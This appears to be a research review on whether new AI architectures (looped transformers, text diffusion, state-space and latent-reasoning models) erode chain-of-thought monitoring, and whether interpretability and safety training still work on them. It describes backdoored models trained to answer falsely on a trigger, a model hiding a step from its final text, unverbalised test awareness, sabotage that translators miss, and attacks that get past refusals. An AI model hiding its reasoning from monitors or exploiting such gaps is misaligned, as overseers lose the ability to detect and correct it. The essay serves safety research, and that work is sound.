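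OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without any chain of thought, and cited UK AISI evaluations that suggest a roughly tenfold increase in time horizon. In an independent test, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) found a smaller increase, to about four times Sol's horizon and seven times GPT-4's. Both results are consistent with the shorter chains of thought, since a model that can do more reasoning internally needs to write less of it out.

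The cause of the fall in monitorability is not public. The reported use of looping is an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. The system card rules out architecture as the main cause of a related change, Astra's greater ability to shape its chain of thought on request, but not as the main cause of the fall in monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth could have contributed significantly. This is compatible with Pachocki's assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as they were.

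If Astra's depth is at most double GPT-4's but its time horizon is seven times as long, depth explains only part of what a model can do without writing. Better training probably explains some of the rest. Another possible explanation, though speculative for Astra, is that its loops share their stored record of earlier tokens. A late loop on one token could then pass results to an early loop on the next, so depth would grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this happens in looped designs of this type.

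Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as adding layers does, and a larger conventional model might also write out less of its reasoning. If he is right, the loss of readability is partly a by-product of making models more capable, and avoiding unusual architectures would not prevent it.

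### Would companies choose latent reasoning?

Looping is a modest step, and companies might stop there. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025), from the research group Aether, lists six reasons to expect a full move to latent reasoning and seven reasons not to, including several on each side that concern money.

One reason to expect models to move away from reasoning in text is that writing a token discards most of the information in the model's hidden state. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many. Much of that information may be useless for the next step, and choosing a word may even help the model by keeping errors from accumulating. Still, it would be surprising if the best medium for a computer's reasoning were one that evolved for human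 speech.

Latent reasoning could also cost less to run. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) notes that looping lets a model compute more without using more memory or a longer context. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that business customers are complaining about their AI bills, and that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison in which an ordinary model beat a looped one that used the same number of operations. The saving probably depends on the alternative. A looped model may cost less than one that writes thousands of extra tokens, but have no advantage over a larger model that costs the same to run.

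Changes in training also make the move easier. A model that carries an internal state from one token to the next generally has to process text in order during pretraining, so it loses the transformer's advantage of parallel processing. This disadvantage matters less in reinforcement learning, which already requires models to produce their answers one token at a time. Leading companies used to use about a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for later stages, but xAI appears to have used similar amounts for both when training Grok 4 in 2025. Secrecy is another motive, because rivals find it harder to distil a model whose reasoning they can't copy, as Kahn points out.

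However, pretraining still favors models that reason in words, because it relies on text. People have written down enormous amounts of step-by-step reasoning, but no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. Customers also want essays, emails and code, so a model that did not think in words would have to translate its conclusions into them. Developers can avoid pretraining a recurrent model by converting an already trained transformer, as Coconut did, but nobody had made this work at large scale when Aether's list appeared.

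Deeper models are slower too. A training run rarely lasts more than about six months, so a model that takes longer on each batch of examples gets through fewer batches. Companies also use readable reasoning themselves, to find out why a model ignored an instruction and to detect misuse. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

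These objections are strongest against designs like Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer, which carry reasoning between steps in vectors. They are weaker against looping, because a looped transformer repeats layers on each token without passing a new kind of state between tokens. It can still process a whole text in parallel during training, and it still writes a chain of thought. Without a restriction, the most likely change is therefore that models will gradually loop more and write shorter chains of thought.

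How far that could go is uncertain. The research model Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, but later looped models have used fewer. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest published by July 2026 with 20 billion weights, used two. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a literature summary that an AI model produced at the request of the essayist who wrote about Astra's architecture. They suggest that large numbers of loops are not yet worthwhile in large models.

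Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood and is now at the evaluation group METR, is less reassured. He says a company could start with a small number of loops and increase it later with little or no retraining. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, the number of layers is fixed before training begins. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

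It is doubtful that concern for safety would keep companies from adopting latent reasoning. Aether's list predicted that they would not stay with readable reasoning for long if latent reasoning proved much more capable. In 2025 a prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first AI systems to transform the economy would reason mainly in text. The list's forecast was slightly more optimistic, but it was made before Astra.

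### How the trend changes the backfire argument

If we use the 47% figure as a rough baseline for the chance that readable text lasts without a restriction, latent reasoning already has a 53% chance of taking over. If a cap on training raised that to 65%, the cap would account for 12 percentage points. Someone who assumed that models would otherwise stay readable would attribute all 65 to the cap, overstating its effect more than five times. If the cap only brought the change forward, for example from 2030 to 2028, the loss would be two years of readable systems. That could still be a serious loss if the most dangerous systems appeared in those two years.

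The trend also makes a switch easier to trigger. When latent reasoning costs three times as much as written reasoning, a rule would have to triple the cost of written reasoning to cause a switch. Once the difference has shrunk to 10%, a rule that raises the cost of written reasoning by slightly more than 10% is enough. A restriction is therefore most likely to make developers switch when they are already close to adopting latent reasoning, which is also when the restriction makes the least difference in the long run.

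A cap might even slow the loss of readability. The more reliable reason Korbak and colleagues give for trusting a chain of thought is that models need it for hard tasks, and Astra needed it less than its predecessors did. If larger or longer training was the main cause, a cap would keep models dependent on written reasoning for longer. If looping was the main cause, a cap would help less, because developers can add loops to a finished model with fairly little further training. OpenAI knows or could find out which mattered more, but outsiders can't yet tell.

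All of this concerns language models, so it bears less on Byrnes's fear of brain-like systems. Those systems would have no chain of thought to lose, and the spread of looping does not show that anybody is close to building one. But the trend does reduce the advantage of language models over brain-like systems. In the break-even model, a restriction backfires if more than 20% of the effort moves to an alternative five times as dangerous. If language models became twice as dangerous because people could no longer follow their reasoning, the break-even share would rise to 40%.

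## Do interpretability tools work on other architectures?

As models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have to learn more from the models' internal computations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers have developed and tested interpretability tools mostly on transformers that write one token at a time. If the tools fail on other architectures, a restriction that pushed developers toward latent reasoning would leave overseers unable to understand a model through either its written reasoning or its internal computations.

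### What the tools assume

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation, training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. The method works on any network, provided that the property corresponds to a direction in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, a simple linear detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. But a probe shows only that information is present. The model may never use it.

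The logit lens depends more on the model's architecture. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into token probabilities. The logit lens applies this conversion at an earlier layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains, this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. A variant called the tuned lens learns a small correction for each layer. Both need a model that produces tokens and keeps its running total in roughly the same format from layer to layer.

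Another problem is that a single activation usually mixes many concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning thousands of "features" and rebuilding each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. The method makes no assumption about how the network produced the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that early optimism about sparse autoencoders has faded even on transformers, but it also found that with better labels for their features, the autoencoders were about as good as a standard fine-tuning method at changing a model's behaviour.

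Two other tools test what causes a model's output. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations. This vector is often the average difference between activations with and without the concept. Both tools require researchers to know where to intervene and to have a clear output to measure.

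Given these requirements, probes and sparse autoencoders should transfer most easily, since they need only lists of numbers. The logit lens should fail where internal states stop resembling tokens. Patching should become harder where information travels by routes that a transformer lacks.

Some of these problems already affect today's leading models. In a mixture of experts, patching one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the new route. Barez and colleagues also note that training one advanced tool for tracing computations can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with only 9 billion weights. Other architectures are therefore being compared with transformers, whose interpretability tools are themselves incomplete and take a lot of compute.

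### State-space and recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first broad test of transfer. It applied three techniques to Mamba and to RWKV, a recurrent model that uses a form of linear attention, and compared the results with transformers of similar size. Nora Belrose had argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire.

Steering worked, but somewhat less strongly than in a transformer. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and by at most 0.2 in a comparable transformer. It had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. Researchers could also intervene on the fixed-size memory of the recurrent designs, which was a new place to steer. When they added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's memory just before it answered a request for a story about dogs,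 it wrote the story in French.

The tuned lens worked well on Mamba and RWKV. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in a transformer, because all three architectures add each layer's output to a running total.

For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes only on easy prompts that mentioned "Alice", where the models answered truthfully. On hard "Bob" questions, the probes still recovered the correct answer from Mamba's activations, scoring above 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The transformer gave similar results. This test is the most relevant of the three to safety because the model's output differs from what it represents internally.

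Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Universality* whether Mamba and transformer models learn the same concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small Mamba model and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size, then ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it. These correlations averaged 0.74.

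Features matched almost as well across architectures as they did between two transformers. Two Pythia models with different random starting points scored 0.76, and changing the architecture lowered the score by only 0.02. Even two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model scored only 0.81. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of features, so the result depends on the choice of tool.

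The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Anything like an intention to deceive would presumably be complex, so the evidence for transfer is weaker for the features that matter most for safety. However, complex features also matched less well between two transformers, which suggests that the difference in architecture is not the main cause of the weaker matches.

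Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba completes repeated phrases with much the same circuit (a group of connected components that does one job) as a transformer. Unlike a transformer, Mamba often stores information about a token in its memory one position late, so an analyst who patched only the token's own position might miss it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied another well-known circuit, which identifies who received something in a sentence with two names.

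Later work has added only limited evidence. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared sparse autoencoder features over 10 million tokens and found no systematic difference between the architectures, but the larger of the two models had only 130 million weights. Nagaraj also reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features fell toward the well-matched end of the scale, so the measure may not separate good matches from poor ones.

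The main gap in the evidence is model size. The largest recurrent model in the 2024 tests had 7 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. Paulo and colleagues also deliberately left out hybrid designs like K3's. Barez and colleagues list basic open questions about recurrent models, including how they store information in memory and how to trace a cause through many updates. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a move to state-space models would make interpretability researchers start over.

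### How readable is DiffusionGemma?

Text diffusion is a harder case because many tools infer what a model is doing from its next token, and a diffusion model predicts many tokens at once. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model released by their own company, Google DeepMind. They asked whether people can understand snapshots of the model's work, and whether people can reconstruct how it got from one snapshot to the next.

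DiffusionGemma is a modified Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights. It generates text on a "canvas" of 256 positions, which it first fills with random tokens. On each pass it predicts every position, keeps the most certain predictions, and fills the other positions with new random tokens. It makes at most 48 passes and usually stops after 12 to 16. If the answer doesn't fit on one canvas, the model adds the finished canvas to its prompt and starts a new one.

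The tokens on the canvas are readable, but DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position to the next step:

S = softmax(ℓ/τ) · W

Here ℓ holds the model's scores for every possible token, W is the table of token embeddings, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the formula favours the highest-scoring tokens. The result is a weighted average of the embeddings. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". The vector can therefore carry several possibilities that never appear in the text. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the ordinary Gemma model if people can read these vectors, and 28.6 times if they can't.

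Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. In one version they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability above 3%. Both versions matched the original model on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so the model did not need the removed information for these tasks.

Engels and colleagues then used 800 real user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% were recognisable guesses, even at the first step, meaning that they matched or closely resembled the final token at that position or at one within ten places of it. This is a generous standard, since a common word such as "the" would often match something nearby by chance. With the eight-token rule, many tokens were unrelated to the final text, especially in later steps. These were probably noise, but the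 researchers could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's published monitorability tests, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. This result is limited because its answers ran over many canvases, which the model generates in order, as a normal language model generates tokens. Its reasoning within a single canvas could be less monitorable. DiffusionGemma also never cheated in the only public test of whether a monitor notices cheating, so that test could not show whether a monitor would catch it.

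The case studies show that the model can write out of order and revise earlier text. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, it first held a one-digit and a two-digit answer at the same time, each with its own spacing for the rest of the sentence. It then put down 9, filled in the reasoning, and corrected the answer to 8. When it wrote code, it often settled the main logic before the variable names and comments that come earlier in the program.

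In the most worrying example, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it. The final text therefore omitted a digit that the reasoning needed, and a monitor could have seen it only by reading the intermediate drafts.

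Reading the states from every pass would take a lot of compute. With two candidate tokens at each of 256 positions over 14 passes, a monitor would have to process 7,168 tokens for every 256 in the answer, or 28 times as many. The logit lens also worked poorly on the layers within each pass, so the readable states are mostly those between passes.

Engels and colleagues warn that later models may not be as transparent. DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable largely because the formula builds them from token embeddings. The intermediate states might become harder to read if a developer dropped that formula, used a canvas large enough to hold whole arguments, or trained heavily for correct results alone.

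Other tools have had some success on diffusion models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B, a diffusion model with 7 billion weights, and used their features to steer it at every step. Replacing Dream's early-layer activations with the autoencoders' simplified versions sometimes improved the model's predictions. This effect was weak or absent in an ordinary language model of the same size. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also develops steering methods for diffusion models.

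### Can researchers decode latent reasoning?

Researchers can apply the logit lens to each of Coconut's internal steps, which are vectors rather than text, to see which tokens it most resembles. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) did this for Coconut and for CODI, a similar method that uses a model that reasons in writing to train one that reasons in vectors. The study used GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights, and gave each six latent steps.

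Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their latent reasoning steps, which are vectors instead of words. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answers without these steps, whereas models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps. When all the models were given the same training data, latent reasoning had almost no advantage over answering immediately. Coconut's high score on one of these tests therefore probably came from its training and not from latent reasoning.

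On arithmetic problems the latent steps did matter, and the researchers could often read them. One problem was to find how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. Coconut's latent steps decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus, and in total. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete standard solution in up to 65–93% of correct answers across the models.

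They also developed a way to find a solution without knowing it in advance, by changing the question and checking that the decoded numbers changed as expected. This worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which an overseer would most want explained.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's latent steps hardly affected its answers, and concluded that the steps act as placeholders. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied how CODI performs calculations in which each result depends on the one before. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary of its findings, models like CODI represent the intermediate results when there are very few steps.

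*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) decoded all the intermediate results in the right order for 39% of questions with CODI, 19% with Coconut, and 46% and 49% with its own models. The CODI and Coconut rates are lower than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's, perhaps because theirs cover only correct answers. The flow-matching study also paired each question with a "twin" and tested whether the model's answer and its decoded reasoning switched to the twin's values together.

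CODI and Coconut failed this test in opposite ways. When CODI's answer switched, its decoded reasoning showed the change only about 40% of the time. Coconut's decoded reasoning showed the twin's values in 45% of pairs, but its answer switched in only 9%. A monitor reading CODI would miss many influences on the answer, and one reading Coconut would often report reasoning that did not affect the answer. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) gives an example of the second error, in which the decoded steps correctly work out that a ship needs five hours to return, but the model answers two.

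Looped transformers might be easier to decode. A model that can stop after a variable number of loops must be able to produce a sensible token after each one, which should keep its internal state close to words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested this on the looped research model Huginn with the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes a state through the model's own closing layers before converting it to tokens. It found limited evidence of readable intermediate steps, and the results varied with the layer and the lens. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which also studies looped models, cautions that later computation might ignore even what a lens shows clearly, so it combined the logit lens with interventions on the model's activations.

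Decoding may also get harder. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that latent reasoning helps a model only if the vectors carry information that tokens would lose, and that reading the vectors as tokens leaves out exactly this information. Coconut and CODI may be fairly readable because they learned from written solutions and make little use of the vectors' capacity to carry more than tokens can. Training a larger model only on whether its answers were right would do less to keep its vectors close to words.

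Developers could deliberately preserve the connection between latent and written reasoning. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes SIM-CoT, a method that adds a decoder during training to tie each latent step to a written one. The method is meant to keep training stable, so in this case the same technique may help both performance and readability.

### Turning activations into sentences

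The logit lens gives single tokens, which are a poor way to express a plan, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

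They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The copies first learn from summaries that another model wrote, which brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the description misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and nobody knows whether the missing part matters.

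Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. NLAs also revealed cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. A less informative chain of thought would leave this kind of reasoning hidden.

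The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. While Claude was writing a couplet, the NLA indicated that Claude planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, turned it back into an activation, and added the difference to the model. When the added difference was large enough, Claude ended the poem with words such as "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

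The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation. An NLA might describe a text about a royal dynasty as mentioning a king who isn't in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so researchers read the descriptions for themes. This is adequate for generating ideas to investigate, but less so for triggering an automatic alarm. Other researchers tested NLAs for open models on mathematics problems that a model solves in a single pass, and the descriptions did not reliably reveal the steps.

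NLAs may not be able to replace a readable chain of thought. *Reflections on Neuralese* raises a problem for any translator. Suppose a user asks two models for secure code, and one intends to write it while the other intends to sabotage it. A translator that learns only to recover the user's request would give the same translation for both. NLAs are better in this respect because they have to reconstruct the activation itself. But if the intention to sabotage accounts for a tiny part of the variation in activations, training does little to make the NLA mention it.

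A model also needs its chain of thought for hard tasks, but it never uses an NLA's description, so adding an NLA would not reduce the opaque serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues measure. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that designs with opaque recurrence could quickly make models much harder to monitor. It suggests checking for this with auditing games, in which investigators try to diagnose a fault that researchers have planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one such game, and AI investigators with NLAs did better than those without.

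Direct comparisons between interpretability tools and written reasoning are rare. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* applied NLAs to an AI monitor to test whether it had detected cheating that it did not report. The NLAs sometimes revealed more than the monitor's stated verdict, but less than its chain of thought. They also caught some cases that the chain of thought missed, so they are more useful as an addition to written reasoning than as a substitute for it.

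An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study, so the method should extend fairly easily to looped transformers and other models that write text. It would not work in this form on a system that had never learned a language.

### Spiking networks and brain-like agents

Researchers know the least about the systems that most worry Byrnes. Barez and colleagues discuss whether interpretability tools transfer to image networks, recurrent models, diffusion models and mixtures of experts, but not to spiking networks or brain-like agents. In a spiking network, information may lie in the timing of pulses. A researcher could count the pulses over a short period and fit a probe to the counts, but this would discard the timing. SpikingBrain should be an easier case, because it still produces tokens.

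Game-playing agents offer a little evidence about systems that learn from experience instead of text. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself, and researchers at DeepMind and Google trained probes that could predict many human chess concepts, such as threats and the balance of material, from its activations. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes on an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning. They found that the agent represented where it was going to push the boxes, and that editing this representation changed its behavior.

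These results suggest that a system without human language need not think in a wholly alien way. But researchers already knew which chess and Sokoban concepts to look for. A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label, and a general agent acting in the real world would presumably have many such concepts. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, though somebody still has to work out what each feature means. None of this work covers the complete design Byrnes has in mind.

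### Models built to be readable

A restriction could also send researchers toward systems that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues list several ways to build them. Some training methods encourage a model to use few features at a time or to attend to few earlier tokens. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the fixed functions inside ordinary networks with learned curves that people can plot and inspect.

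The weight-sparse transformer is the clearest example for language. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow from input to output.

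Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping larger models readable. Under a cap of 10²⁵ training operations, a weight-sparse model would be only about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10²² to 10²³, so a cap would discourage developers from using the design.

Weight-sparse models could still help indirectly if researchers used small ones to learn which circuits to look for in ordinary transformers. Barez and colleagues expect work on existing models to remain important for some time, because companies still deploy models that were not designed to be interpretable.

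### Which tools have researchers tried?

In the table, "tested" means there are results on models with billions of weights. "Partly" means the results are mixed or come only from small models or narrow tasks. "Untested" means none of the studies named above reports a result.

| Architecture | Probes | Logit or tuned lens | Sparse autoencoders | Patching | Steering | NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
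| Ordinary transformer | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Mamba and RWKV | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | Tested | Untested |
| Text diffusion | Untested | Partly | Tested | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| Latent reasoning (Coconut, CODI) | Untested | Partly | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Looped transformer | Untested | Partly | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |
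| Spiking network | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Game-playing agent | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| Complete brain-like agent | No system yet | No system yet | No system yet | No system yet | No system yet | No system yet |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |

A tool that hasn't been tested on an architecture may still work on it. Looped and weight-sparse transformers are similar enough to ordinary ones that most of the blanks in their rows are probably there because few researchers have looked, and a few months of research could fill them. For spiking networks and brain-like agents, researchers would first have to work out what to measure.

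## Do alignment training and safety tests carry over?

Alignment training, which tries to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, works mostly on behaviour. Developers can reward a model for good answers without understanding its internal computations, so alignment methods could carry over to a new architecture even if interpretability tools did not, as long as the new system meets each method's requirements.

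### What the methods need

Behavioural tests depend least on a system's architecture, because the tester only supplies inputs and observes outputs. The same list of dangerous requests works on a transformer, a state-space model or a text diffusion model. Testing an agent that acts instead of writing requires a simulated environment in place of the list. Either way, the results are less reliable if the system can recognise a test or keeps learning after it.

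In preference training, people (or a model in their place) compare outputs, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. This requires a system that developers can adjust and outputs that somebody can judge. The outputs can be text or something else, such as videos of a robot.

Training on written principles requires more of a model than other alignment methods do, because the model must already understand the language the principles are written in. The developer writes rules in ordinary language, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, which then become training data. Looped transformers, state-space models and diffusion models meet this requirement if they learned from text. A brain-like agent that had never learned a language would not, although developers could have a language model judge its behaviour against the principles.

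### Preference training on diffusion models

A common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation, starts from pairs of answers in which the judges preferred one to the other. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it the probability π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy.

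An ordinary language model can calculate these probabilities exactly. If it gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.18. A diffusion model could fill in the same three tokens in six different orders, or several at once, so no single product gives the answer's probability. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability by blanking out random parts of the answer and averaging the model's predictions for the blanks.

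These estimates are noisy. Taking eight samples instead of one reduced the variance of the score by a factor of 44, and using the same random blanks for the model and its frozen copy also reduced it greatly. With the extra samples, this stage of training took about eight times as much compute, but still less than 0.5% as much as pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose from 62.2 to 66.2 on a test of following precise instructions and from 10.0 to 14.3 on a set of difficult user requests. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts to LLaDA a different method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Preference training therefore works on this architecture with some changes to the mathematics. However, Zhu and colleagues' tests measured helpfulness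 and ability, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Is the architecture or the training to blame?

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals in three diffusion models, LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. The five kinds of test ranged from direct harmful requests to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the average share of harmful outputs.

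| Model | As released | After preference training on safety examples | After training designed for diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on 350,000 preference pairs, yet it started out almost as unsafe as LLaDA. Those pairs came from subjects such as writing, mathematics and programming. When Jeung and colleagues used the same method on LLaDA with safety examples, harmful outputs fell by almost two-thirds, so the architecture is probably not why the earlier training improved safety so little.

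The improvement in the last column does reflect a difference in architecture. Safety training usually teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal, which helps if the model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in the middle of an answer first. Jeung and colleagues therefore blanked out random parts of harmful texts and trained the models to put an end-of-text marker in every blank, so that they would learn to stop wherever harmful content appeared. LLaDA's average score on general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 66.6 to 66.2 after this training.

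The gap between the last two columns is only a rough measure of the architecture's contribution, because the two methods used different training examples and Jeung and colleagues did not run the same tests on an ordinary transformer. Transformers also have a version of this weakness, since their safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The gap almost disappears on direct requests, where LLaDA's rate of harmful outputs was 2.5% after preference training and 2.1% after the training designed for diffusion. The architecture seems to matter mainly when someone tries to defeat the training.

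Poor training can also undo a model's safe behaviour. When Jeung and colleagues trained Dream only on helpful answers to safe questions, its rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 0.2% to 31.5%. This is not limited to diffusion models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by Huawei researchers, found that later training and distillation may systematically weaken a model's safety.

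One failure is specific to diffusion models and occurs while they are writing. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of an emerging refusal in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model wrote the refusal words in only about 4% of them. In safe answers it wrote them 98% of the time. An ordinary language model writes each token as soon as it chooses it, whereas a diffusion model can favour a refusal for several steps and then drop it. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe answers without retraining by making the model write a refusal when signs of it persisted.

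Researchers disagree about which part of a diffusion model's answer matters most for safety. Wang and colleagues found the strongest effects at the beginning, but Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found them in the middle and used reinforcement learning to train LLaDA to refuse there. The wording of their test could explain part of this result, because Xie and colleagues varied it along with the position, while Wang and colleagues kept it the same. Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA writes mostly from left to right, though it doesn't have to, which may be why methods made for ordinary models work on it as well as they do.

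All of this evidence comes from small models. It suggests that safety training would be weaker for a time if developers moved to text diffusion, but the fixes so far have taken little compute. Xie and colleagues' training took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

### State-space and hybrid models

There is less evidence about state-space models, and it comes more from safety tools than from alignment training. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which mixes state-space layers with attention. They found that all three represent refusal much as transformers do, though researchers have to read it at a different place in each architecture.

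This let them reuse a detector of harmful requests. When they had only a few labelled examples for Falcon-Mamba, a detector carried over from a transformer caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful requests than one trained on those examples alone, with the false-alarm rate held at 5% for both. They also used a detector to trigger stronger refusals. Against an attack designed to get past the defence, this cut the attack's success rate from 15% to 1%, although a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector worked just as well.

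Falcon-Mamba already refused some harmful requests before Bosco and Srinivasan changed anything, so its developers' fine-tuning had some effect. To find out whether preference training works as well on a state-space model as on a transformer, researchers would have to train one of each on the same data and compare them.

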